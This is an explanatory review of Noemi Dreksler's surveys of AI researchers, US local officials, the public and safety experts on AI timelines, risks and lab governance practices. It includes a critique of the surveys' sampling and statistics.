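# Noemi Dreksler's surveys of public and expert opinion on AI risk

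## Noemi Dreksler's career and how to read her surveys

Noemi Dreksler is a psychologist who studies what the public, AI researchers and officials think about artificial intelligence (AI) and about how societies should govern it. She is a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that works on policy for advanced AI. She led GovAI's survey research before moving to its risk management team.

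Dreksler holds a BA in psychology and philosophy and a DPhil (doctorate) in experimental psychology from the University of Oxford, and an MSc in organisational psychology from University College London. According to GovAI's staff page *Noemi Dreksler*, she now works on how the companies that build the most advanced models manage risk, and on how outsiders can check their claims. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI, funded much of the survey work. In October 2021 it gave her $231,608 over two years for surveys of experts and the public. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Noemi Dreksler*, a page by the same grantmakers, lists Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung among her collaborators.

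Dreksler's share of the work differs from survey to survey. Zhang, a political scientist, led the main papers on machine-learning researchers, and Dreksler is the fourth author of the first, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). She is the first author of the public-opinion work, which includes a review of existing research. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) presents that review for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

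| Who answered | Fieldwork | Published | Dreksler's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2019 | 2021 and 2022 | Co-author; Baobao Zhang led |
| Local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | 2025 | Second author; equal contribution with Sophia Hatz and Kevin Wei |
| US and European publics | 2023 | 2023 (preliminary results) | First author |
| Experts on AI safety and governance | 2023 | 2023 | Second author; Jonas Schuett led |
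| AI researchers and US adults, on subjective experience in AI | 2024 | 2025 | First author |
| Nobody new (review of existing polls and studies) | None | 2025 | First author |

### Who answers, and how many

A representative sample has the same make-up as the population it stands for. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) recruited 825 US adults through the online platform Prolific and matched them to the US population only on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. People who fill in online questionnaires for money may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and party, and the matching does not correct for that.

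In a purposive sample, researchers pick people for what they know. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2023, and 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society answered. Such a sample can show what well-placed people think, but it is a poor guide to the share of all experts who think the same, since nobody has a list of all experts to compare it with.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. For the same 2025 paper, Dreksler and her co-authors emailed 10,550 randomly selected AI researchers. The invitation reached 9,407 of them, and 582 (6.2%) took part. A low rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If researchers were evenly split, but 8% of the worried ones replied and only 4% of the unworried, the results would show two worried researchers for every unworried one. To limit this, the team's invitation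 mentioned AI but not the specific topic. Low rates are also normal in good surveys of the general public. NORC, a US research organisation that recruits households at random, reported 7.7% for one of its regular national surveys. About a quarter of the households it approached had agreed to join its pool, and 31% of the members it then invited completed the questionnaire.

Weighting can correct mismatches between a sample and the population, but only for traits that somebody has measured. If a sample has 60 women and 40 men but the population is evenly split, the analyst counts each woman as 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men favour a law, the raw figure is 62% and the weighted figure is 60%.

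Even a perfect random draw misses the true figure by some amount, and the margin of error says how large that miss is likely to be. For 1,000 respondents and an opinion split down the middle it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an even split, where random variation is greatest. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that in 95 of 100 such samples the result falls within the margin of the true value. A finding of 50% therefore means roughly 47% to 53%. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 only halves the margin. Weighting widens it, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. NORC had 1,144 respondents, which gives a margin of 2.9 points by the formula, but it reported 3.9 after allowing for its weights.

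This arithmetic doesn't apply to a hand-picked group of experts. The formula measures the error that comes from drawing people at random, where everyone has what *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, a template for pollsters, calls a "known non-zero probability" of selection. Nobody knows that probability for an expert whom the researchers chose by reputation. For a group of 51, the formula gives a margin of about 14 points, but that figure would be meaningful only if the experts had been drawn at random. The real uncertainty comes from whom the researchers thought of and who agreed to answer, and inviting more people from the same circles would not reduce it. A milder form of the problem affects volunteers on Prolific and any random sample in which most people decline.

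### What the questions do to the answers

For most questions in these surveys, respondents rate their agreement with a statement, such as "AI should be regulated by the government", on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (-2) to strongly agree (2). An average of 0 can mean that everyone is neutral or that the group is split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement, so it is worth checking the percentages behind an average.

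Acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they read, inflates support for anything that researchers phrase as a proposal. Researchers can check for it by also asking about the opposite statement. In the survey on subjective experience, 66% of the public agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems with such experience, and 70% rejected the statement that governments should never regulate them, even though acquiescence bias would have pushed people to agree with it.

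A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. For example, fewer people may say yes when asked whether the state should "forbid" something than when asked whether it should "not allow" it, though both mean the same policy. Researchers can measure such effects by randomly assigning people to different wordings.

Surveys of separate samples can show how overall support changes over time, but not how many people changed their minds. If support for a law rises from 50% to 60%, a tenth of the population may have come to support it, or a quarter may have done so while 15% turned against it. Telling these cases apart requires a panel, in which the same people answer again at a later date.

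### Local US officials before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local politicians about six months before and six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, asking the same questions both times. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys local governments, drew a separate random sample for each wave from its list of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave (April and May 2022) received 524 complete responses and the second (May and June 2023) received 504.

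The main text of the article gives no response rate. It was probably low. For *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a trial of policy briefs on obesity in early 2022, CivicPulse emailed officials up to three times and paid them nothing. Surveys of local governments in general have also been drawing fewer answers over the years, especially online, according to Urban Affairs Review's *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?*

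The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between samples of this size, so the overall rise of 18 points is not noise. A change in the party mix doesn't explain it either, since Republicans, the more sceptical group, made up 55% of the first sample and 59% of the second. In the preprint, Hatz and colleagues find that the officials' home areas are somewhat more Democratic than the national average. The published percentages are unweighted, so they may be slightly high, but this tilt is nearly the same in both years and cannot account for the increase.

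It is less certain that the parties converged. The gap between them halved, from 32 points to 16, but the test for a larger rise among Republicans fell just short of statistical significance. The cause is also uncertain. ChatGPT's release was the most visible event of those twelve months, but GPT-4 and Google's Bard also came out then, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

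Support for specific measures did not change significantly. Across both waves, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority (58%) opposed. Democrats supported most of the proposals more than Republicans did. The design is too weak to show that support rose only for regulation in principle and not for particular measures. Each official saw only five of the fifteen proposals, which leaves about 170 answers per proposal in each wave, too few for a shift of less than 10 points or so to stand out. The sample is also too small to be sure that a majority supported bias audits of hiring software, which 52% favoured.

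Officials expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, though 62% also expected more innovation. These specific expectations barely changed between the waves, but answers to a broader question about AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 did. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Hatz and colleagues also used that question to test framing, by having some officials, chosen at random, first read a reminder that children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. The reminder moved the average answer by 0.12 on a scale from -2 to 2, too little to distinguish from chance.

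Of the local officials surveyed, 54% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The survey covered only local politicians, so the results may not hold for state legislators or members of Congress.

### Whether AI systems could have subjective experience

In May 2024 Dreksler and colleagues asked the 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults mentioned above whether an AI system will ever have subjective experience, meaning "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The researchers had all published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. Some respondents gave a probability for each of three dates. The median researcher put the chance that such a system already existed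 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the median member of the public said 5%, 30% and 60%. Other respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both researchers and the public, but for a 90% chance it was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The public's answers to the two versions are hard to reconcile, since a 90% chance by 2075 is far more confident than a 60% chance by 2100. One likely reason is that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". When the team fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers, the midpoints did not differ significantly between the two versions, or between researchers and the public. Asked separately for the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, the median researcher said 10% and the median member of the public 25%. The groups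 differed more over what to do, with 41% of the public agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems, against 17% of researchers. Dreksler and her co-authors treat the forecasts more as evidence of current attitudes than as predictions, which seems right because specialists in consciousness themselves disagree on the question.

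## Machine-learning researchers on AI progress and governance

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues) was published in June 2022, but the researchers it surveyed gave their forecasts in September and October 2019, before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. A technical error had removed some questions for part of the sample, so the team sent out a corrected survey in March 2020. The 2021 paper on governance uses data from the same survey.

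The team contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. The forecasts include 296 of them and leave out 214 who skipped the forecasting questions, 12 who rated an event less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, and 2 who typed something other than numbers. In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues report the same 524 responses out of 3,030 people contacted (17%), including people from an earlier survey. Junior academics were more likely to take part, with PhD students making up a third of respondents but a fifth of a random sample of people who didn't respond.

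Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and several colleagues, including Zhang and Dafoe, ran the earlier survey in 2016, putting similar questions to authors from the 2015 conferences. In 2019 the team contacted all 352 respondents to that survey again. It received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's 2016 answers, and those 49 people form the panel.

### From three answers to one forecast

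The main question was when human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. The team defined it as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Some respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three points on a graph of probability against years.

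The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and climb towards 100%. Each curve is defined by two numbers, its scale and its shape. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape sets how the probability builds up. A low shape value puts much of the probability in the early years and leaves a long tail, while a high value keeps it near zero at first and then concentrates the rise around the middle. A computer tried different pairs of scale and shape to find the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the three points.

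To get a group forecast, the team took the median of everybody's shapes and, separately, the median of everybody's scales. The three researchers in this example are invented:

| Invented researcher | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 years | 50 years | 117 years | 2 | 30 |
| Ben | 11 years | 27 years | 53 years | 3 | 10 |
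| Chloe | 2 years | 14 years | 46 years | 1 | 20 |
| Group curve | 11 years | 34 years | 78 years | 2 (median) | 20 (median) |

For a shape of 2 and a scale of 20, the probability that HLMI exists after t years is

1 − (1 + t/20) × e^(−t/20).

At t = 34 this comes to 1 − 2.7 × 0.183, or about 51%, so the group passes 50% just before year 34, which is 2053 counting from 2019. The group curve matches no one's own curve, because its shape comes from Ana and its scale from Chloe. Its 50% date is also later than the median of the three personal dates (Ben's 27 years). Grace's team had instead averaged everyone's probabilities for each year in the original analysis of the 2016 survey. With these invented numbers, averaging gives a 50% date between 27 and 28 years away.

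The choice of method can therefore move a forecast by several years. Zhang and colleagues departed from their published analysis plan by switching to medians, with good reason, because a few respondents gave extremely large numbers. When asked when AI would be 90% likely to prove publishable mathematical theorems, one person answered 60,000 years, which helped pull the mean to 3,067 years, while the median was 45. For HLMI, both methods put the 50% date at about the same year. Another problem remains, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100% and so cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. This probably makes the far end of the group forecast too confident.

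### Human-level machine intelligence by 2060

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2016 | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| Conference authors, 2019 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Panel of 49, answers from 2016 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| Panel of 49, answers from 2019 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

Zhang and colleagues read the first two rows, which they calculated with the same method, as a sign that expert views were stable. But the two surveys asked about slightly different milestones. The 2016 respondents forecast "high-level" machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a higher bar than the 90% of tasks in the 2019 survey, so unchanged views should have produced an earlier date in 2019. Expert forecasts may therefore have shifted slightly later, even though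 the dates are nearly identical.

The panel results point the same way, and panel members saw the 2016 definition both times. Their 50% date moved 14 years later, but with only 49 people that could be chance. The shift also came from only one version of the question. Among the 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who named years for fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which puts it at roughly the same calendar date.

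The wording also mattered in the main sample. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date, counted in years from the survey, and the coefficient for naming years was -0.570. Since e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57, people who named years gave timelines about 43% shorter than the others did, for example 23 years instead of 40. Zhang and colleagues misread the coefficient and write "57% shorter". They make a similar mistake with researchers who took their first degree in Asia, reporting timelines 49% shorter than those of researchers educated in North America when the difference was about 38%.

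The team tested many possible predictors at once, some of which would look significant by luck. None of them, including the two above, was significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for this. The wording effect is probably still real, because it also appeared in the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

### How good or bad the outcome would be

The team also asked 373 respondents, including panel members, to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad" (the example given was human extinction).

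These five medians add up to 75%. Each person's answers had to total 100%, but the medians don't have to, because each can come from a different person. For example, if there were only three people, and one put everything on "good", another on "neutral" and the third on "bad", the median for each outcome would be zero.

The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 7%, but the median was 2%, so some respondents must have given figures well above the median. At the other end, 11% of respondents ruled out everything except the two good outcomes. Zhang and colleagues suggest these respondents may be overconfident.

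### Forecasts that can be checked

HLMI may be decades away, but the survey also covered 22 narrower milestones, and the predicted dates for some have since passed. Each respondent forecast three milestones, so a typical milestone received about 35 to 45 forecasts.

| Milestone | 50% chance by, 2016 survey | 50% chance by, 2019 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033 | 2024 | Met in March 2020 |
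| Match the best entrants in the Putnam Competition | 2059 | 2030 | Met in December 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058 | 2034 | Unclear |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2056 | 2044 | Met at least in part |

The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible for a well-resourced lab, and the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public. A milestone has to be feasible before anyone can achieve it, so the 2019 dates should have been later if nobody had changed their mind. They were earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys. But the evidence for individual milestones is weak. The bestseller date changed by almost 25 years, but only 27 people forecast it in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

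The Mathematical Association of America runs the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. To meet the milestone, an AI system must "perform as well as the best human entrants". More than 4,300 students sat the December 2025 exam, which has twelve problems worth ten points each, and the top score was 110, according to the association's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Several AI systems have solved all twelve problems. One is described in *LEAP* (2026) and uses a language model to build a proof in steps and correct it with feedback from the proof checker Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, solved none of the problems in 128 attempts when it had to write each formal proof without such feedback. Two other systems, Numina-Lean-Agent and Axiom, also report solving all twelve. Lean solutions were public by the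 end of December 2025, according to *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026). That paper describes a similar experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve in a different proof checker, Rocq. The 2019 group had put a 25% chance on the milestone being met by mid-2026.

The theorem milestone requires a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that are "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and to come up with those theorems itself. AI systems now produce proofs of that standard, about 18 years before the year by which the 2019 group gave the milestone a 50% chance. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians had already posed, even a famous one, does not meet the full criterion, so the remaining doubt is how regularly AI systems independently find theorems worth proving.

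The bestseller criterion is to "write a novel that reaches the New York Times best-seller list". This is hard to check because the list ranks books by sales, regardless of how they were written, an author who relied on AI has little reason to say so, and the wording doesn't specify how much a person may edit or rewrite.

Some forecasts were too early. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that AI would be able to outplay the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but no system had done so when the paper came out in 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about four milestones by January 2022, and it had reached two. Researchers who expected the milestones early also did not tend to expect HLMI early. An early Putnam result is therefore weak evidence that those who expected it were right about HLMI.

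### Later surveys of AI researchers

Researchers' timelines shortened abruptly after ChatGPT's release. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those they contacted. As a group, respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When Grace's team asked the same question in 2022, the date was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

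The 2023 result is not directly comparable with the 2019 survey's date of 2060. Grace and colleagues kept the stricter "every task" definition, asked about feasibility, and averaged the curves. Averaging gives 2061 for the 2016 survey, while the median method gives 2058. This difference is too small to explain the change since 2019, and the stricter definition should have made the 2023 date later, so researchers' forecasts probably did move earlier.

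These dates are better evidence of the direction in which opinion is moving than of when the machines will arrive, because the forecasts vary so much with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when all occupations would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event as high-level machine intelligence. The 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later, and they could not explain the gap. People who named years for fixed probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

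The median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% probability in 2023, the same as in 2016 and up from 2% in 2019. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, argues against asking researchers for probabilities, because this treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The team's own survey asked about attitudes instead. They collected the answers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study it as social scientists. They analysed 4,260 responses and report a response rate of 7.6%.

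Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when an open question asked what one thing worried them most about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in media and policy. The result does not contradict the 2023 survey, because the open question measured what worries researchers most, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. A person can put a 5% chance on human extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) are separate categories. Together with existential risk they come to about 10% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories.

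In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, is inevitable. The team didn't define AGI or give a date, so this figure can't be compared with the HLMI forecasts.

### Whom researchers trusted, and what they wanted

In the governance half of Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). They most trusted non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, they trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook or the Chinese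 firms Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. The company ratings are the most likely to be out of date, since OpenAI had only just added a profit-making arm when the researchers answered.

The researchers differed most from the US public, whom Zhang and Dafoe had surveyed in 2018, over the military. Researchers working in the US gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56, one of the public's highest ratings. Researchers rated the United Nations higher than the public did, with the public giving it 1.06.

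Researchers and the public both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important problems for companies and governments to manage. Researchers rated the risks of competition between the US and China over AI lower than the public did (1.77 versus 2.52 out of 3). Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may take the risk seriously but doubt that companies and governments can manage it. Researchers also attached less importance than the public to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", but slightly more to preventing failures of critical AI systems. The public's rating may overstate its concern about alignment, since few people would call safe and trustworthy systems unimportant.

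In the team's 2019 survey, 68% of researchers said that AI safety research should have higher priority, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey that defined the field differently. The 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which many researchers would count as ordinary good engineering. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the 2016 definition and others the same definition with one added example. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and 70% of respondents overall wanted higher priority. Support had therefore grown by 2023 even on the narrower definition, though the 2019 survey alone was not enough to establish this.

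In the survey, 59% of the researchers agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", a serious discussion of the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. Only 20% agreed strongly, and acquiescence bias may have raised the total. Most researchers also favoured openness, but while 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model, which others could use most directly.

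Researchers' views on military work depended on the application. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, were strongly opposed by 58% of researchers, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer would probably follow through, since saying so in a survey commits them to nothing. But some 3,000 Google employees did protest in 2018, signing a petition against Project Maven, the company's computer-vision work for the US Department of Defense, and Google let the contract lapse. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

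## Experts on what AGI labs should do

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues picked 92 specialists in AI safety and governance and asked them what "AGI labs" should do. The 2019 survey had gone to everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences, whatever they worked on. "AGI labs" are companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The team also included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

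Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of the 92 experts (55%) responded. They rated 50 statements on a scale from -2 to 2, with an "I don't know" option. Thirty statements were compulsory, and the other twenty each received 36 to 39 answers. The team drew the statements from labs' existing practices and stated plans, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues.

### Agreement in general and in particular

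Averaged across the statements, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score was 1.39. The table gives the five highest-scoring statements and six that scored lower.

| Practice | What the lab would do | Agree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Identify and evaluate a powerful model's risks before releasing it | 98% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, aid misuse or manipulate people | 98% | 1.88 |
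| Third-party model audits | Commission outsiders to examine a model before release | 98% | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions | Limit who can use a released model, and how | 98% | 1.80 |
| Red teaming | Commission outsiders to attack a model in search of flaws | 98% | 1.76 |
| Treat updates like new models | Repeat the risk assessment after a significant update | 80% | 1.14 |
| Treat internal deployment like external | Assess the risks before using a model inside the company | 78% | 0.97 |
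| Notify a state actor | Tell an appropriate government body before release | 73% | 0.90 |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | Let other labs' researchers examine a model before release | 59% | 0.72 |
| Avoid capability jumps | Not release a model far more capable than any existing one | 57% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | Tell other labs before release | 42% | 0.44 |

In a compulsory question, 98% means all but one respondent. The low scores mostly reflect indifference or uncertainty, since no statement drew more than 16% disagreement. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, with 13% disagreeing, 29% neutral and 16% answering that they didn't know. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought this practice unworkable.

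Support tends to be lower for statements that commit labs to something more definite. Risk assessment scored 1.90 for releases in general, but 1.14 when repeated for updates and 0.97 for labs' own internal use. Nearly everyone wanted "appropriate safety restrictions", but releasing models in stages scored only 1.33. Releasing them only through an interface that keeps the model on the company's own computers scored 1.19, even though labs would only have to "strongly consider" it.

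Cost seems to matter less than one might expect. Pausing development would be among the most expensive things on the list for a lab, yet it scored 1.61. The statement applied only if a lab found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", so each respondent could imagine a threshold high enough to justify a pause. The team didn't randomly assign different wordings, so the survey can't separate the effects of cost, precision and familiarity. Familiarity clearly played some part, since a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk that Schuett and colleagues concede they should have explained better.

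### Did lab staff agree more than academics?

Schuett and colleagues report an average score of 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society (think tanks and non-profits) and 1.16 among academics. In *New Survey*, their June 2023 summary, they write that "experts closest to the technology show the highest average agreement". The published numbers don't support this claim, which would be notable because lab staff would have to work under the practices.

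The team compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test. If each person has one score, the test pairs every lab employee with every academic, and U is the number of pairs in which the lab employee has the higher score, with ties counting as half. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics, there are 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U could not exceed 325. The paper reports a U of 325,295, so the team must have pooled the individual ratings, up to 1,250 from lab staff and 650 from academics.

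The test assumes that the ratings are independent, but fifty ratings from one person are not. Someone who readily chooses "strongly agree" will do so on many statements, and pooling counts that habit up to fifty times. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is therefore much too strong. The U reported for the comparison with civil society (1,106,715) is also too large, because groups of 25 and 13 people rating 50 statements can produce at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs.

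The reported group averages also don't match the mean scores the paper lists for each statement. Averaging those scores gives 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. Giving more weight to statements with more answers would not restore the reported order, since academics averaged 1.61 on the thirty compulsory statements and lab staff 1.42. The demographic breakdown has 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, while the table of scores by sector has 11 of each, possibly because some people chose more than one sector. But both have 25 lab staff, so a change in who counted as an academic cannot explain why the reported lab average is 1.54 and the average calculated from the statement scores is 1.42.

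Lab staff were sometimes the least supportive group on individual statements. They scored notifying governments at 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics, and pausing at 1.36, compared with 1.91 in both other groups. They were more supportive of scrutiny by other labs, scoring it at 1.22, compared with 0.33 among academics and 0.17 in civil society. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with fifty statements, some large gaps will appear by chance.

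### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

The main concern in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) was that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged that they probably favoured experts they knew, and that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. They also argued that the field was small enough for 92 people to include many of its leaders. That is a fair defence of the number of people, but it doesn't address the concern about their views. Of the 33 respondents who let the team publish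 their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, one at GovAI itself and none at OpenAI. In the 2019 survey, 59% of the machine-learning researchers supported pre-publication review, compared with 98% of the hand-picked experts in 2023. The wording differed and four years had passed, but the 39-point gap suggests that the experts' views were far from typical of AI researchers.

According to *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, the second evaluator pointed to a circularity in the survey, since the team drew some statements from lab practice and then asked lab staff to approve them. Schuett and colleagues disclose where the statements came from but don't discuss this problem. It matters most for practices that labs had already adopted, such as red teaming, and less for a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Labs did not appear to have either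 at the time, yet both scored about 1.4.

The evaluators also noted that people can agree with a practice in principle without considering its drawbacks. A respondent who supports outside audits might reconsider if an audit delayed a release by six months. Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call the result "a feature, not a bug", because broad agreement gives standard-setters a place to start and they can work out the details later. Such agreement helps in deciding what to discuss next, but a regulator can't infer from it how much delay or expense the experts would accept. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole survey, which left little time to weigh such things. The survey also didn't specify when labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have meant immediately and others only as AGI approaches.

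The team held a workshop on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, that addressed the trade-offs more directly. The 21 participants discussed why good practices might not spread. They mentioned that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, that cooperation between labs could break antitrust law, and that a lab's records of known risks could be used as evidence against it in court.

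Another criticism concerns the paper's advice that labs "need to improve their risk management practices", which a survey of what experts want cannot justify by itself. Schuett and colleagues also relied on finding no public sign of a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team at any lab. Their argument therefore depends partly on how much the labs disclosed, and they admit that it was not always clear which practices labs already followed.

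### What became of four practices

Since 2023 many companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. The main places to look for the surveyed practices are these frameworks and two laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025.

**Third-party audits.** At the time of the survey, OpenAI had said it planned to commission outside audits of its models. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). These checks examine a company's conduct or security, whereas the 2023 survey statement was about examining each powerful model before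 release. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but doesn't require them to use any. Experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought outside audits would help, though several said that many risks have no standard test, and some mentioned the burden on companies.

**Capability evaluations** are the most widely adopted of these practices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many frameworks include them, mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Companies differ over how often to test, what result should trigger action and how much safety margin to leave below that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies,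 rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them.

A test is useful only if the company knows what to do with the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies on how they analyse and evaluate risk, including whether they have a clear policy for halting development. The median score was 17% and the highest was OpenAI's, at 28%, though these figures depend on the assessors' own criteria. None of the twelve tried to show that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the limits it had set. That gap concerns a question Schuett and colleagues left open in 2023, when they called for more work on what labs should do after detecting a dangerous capability.

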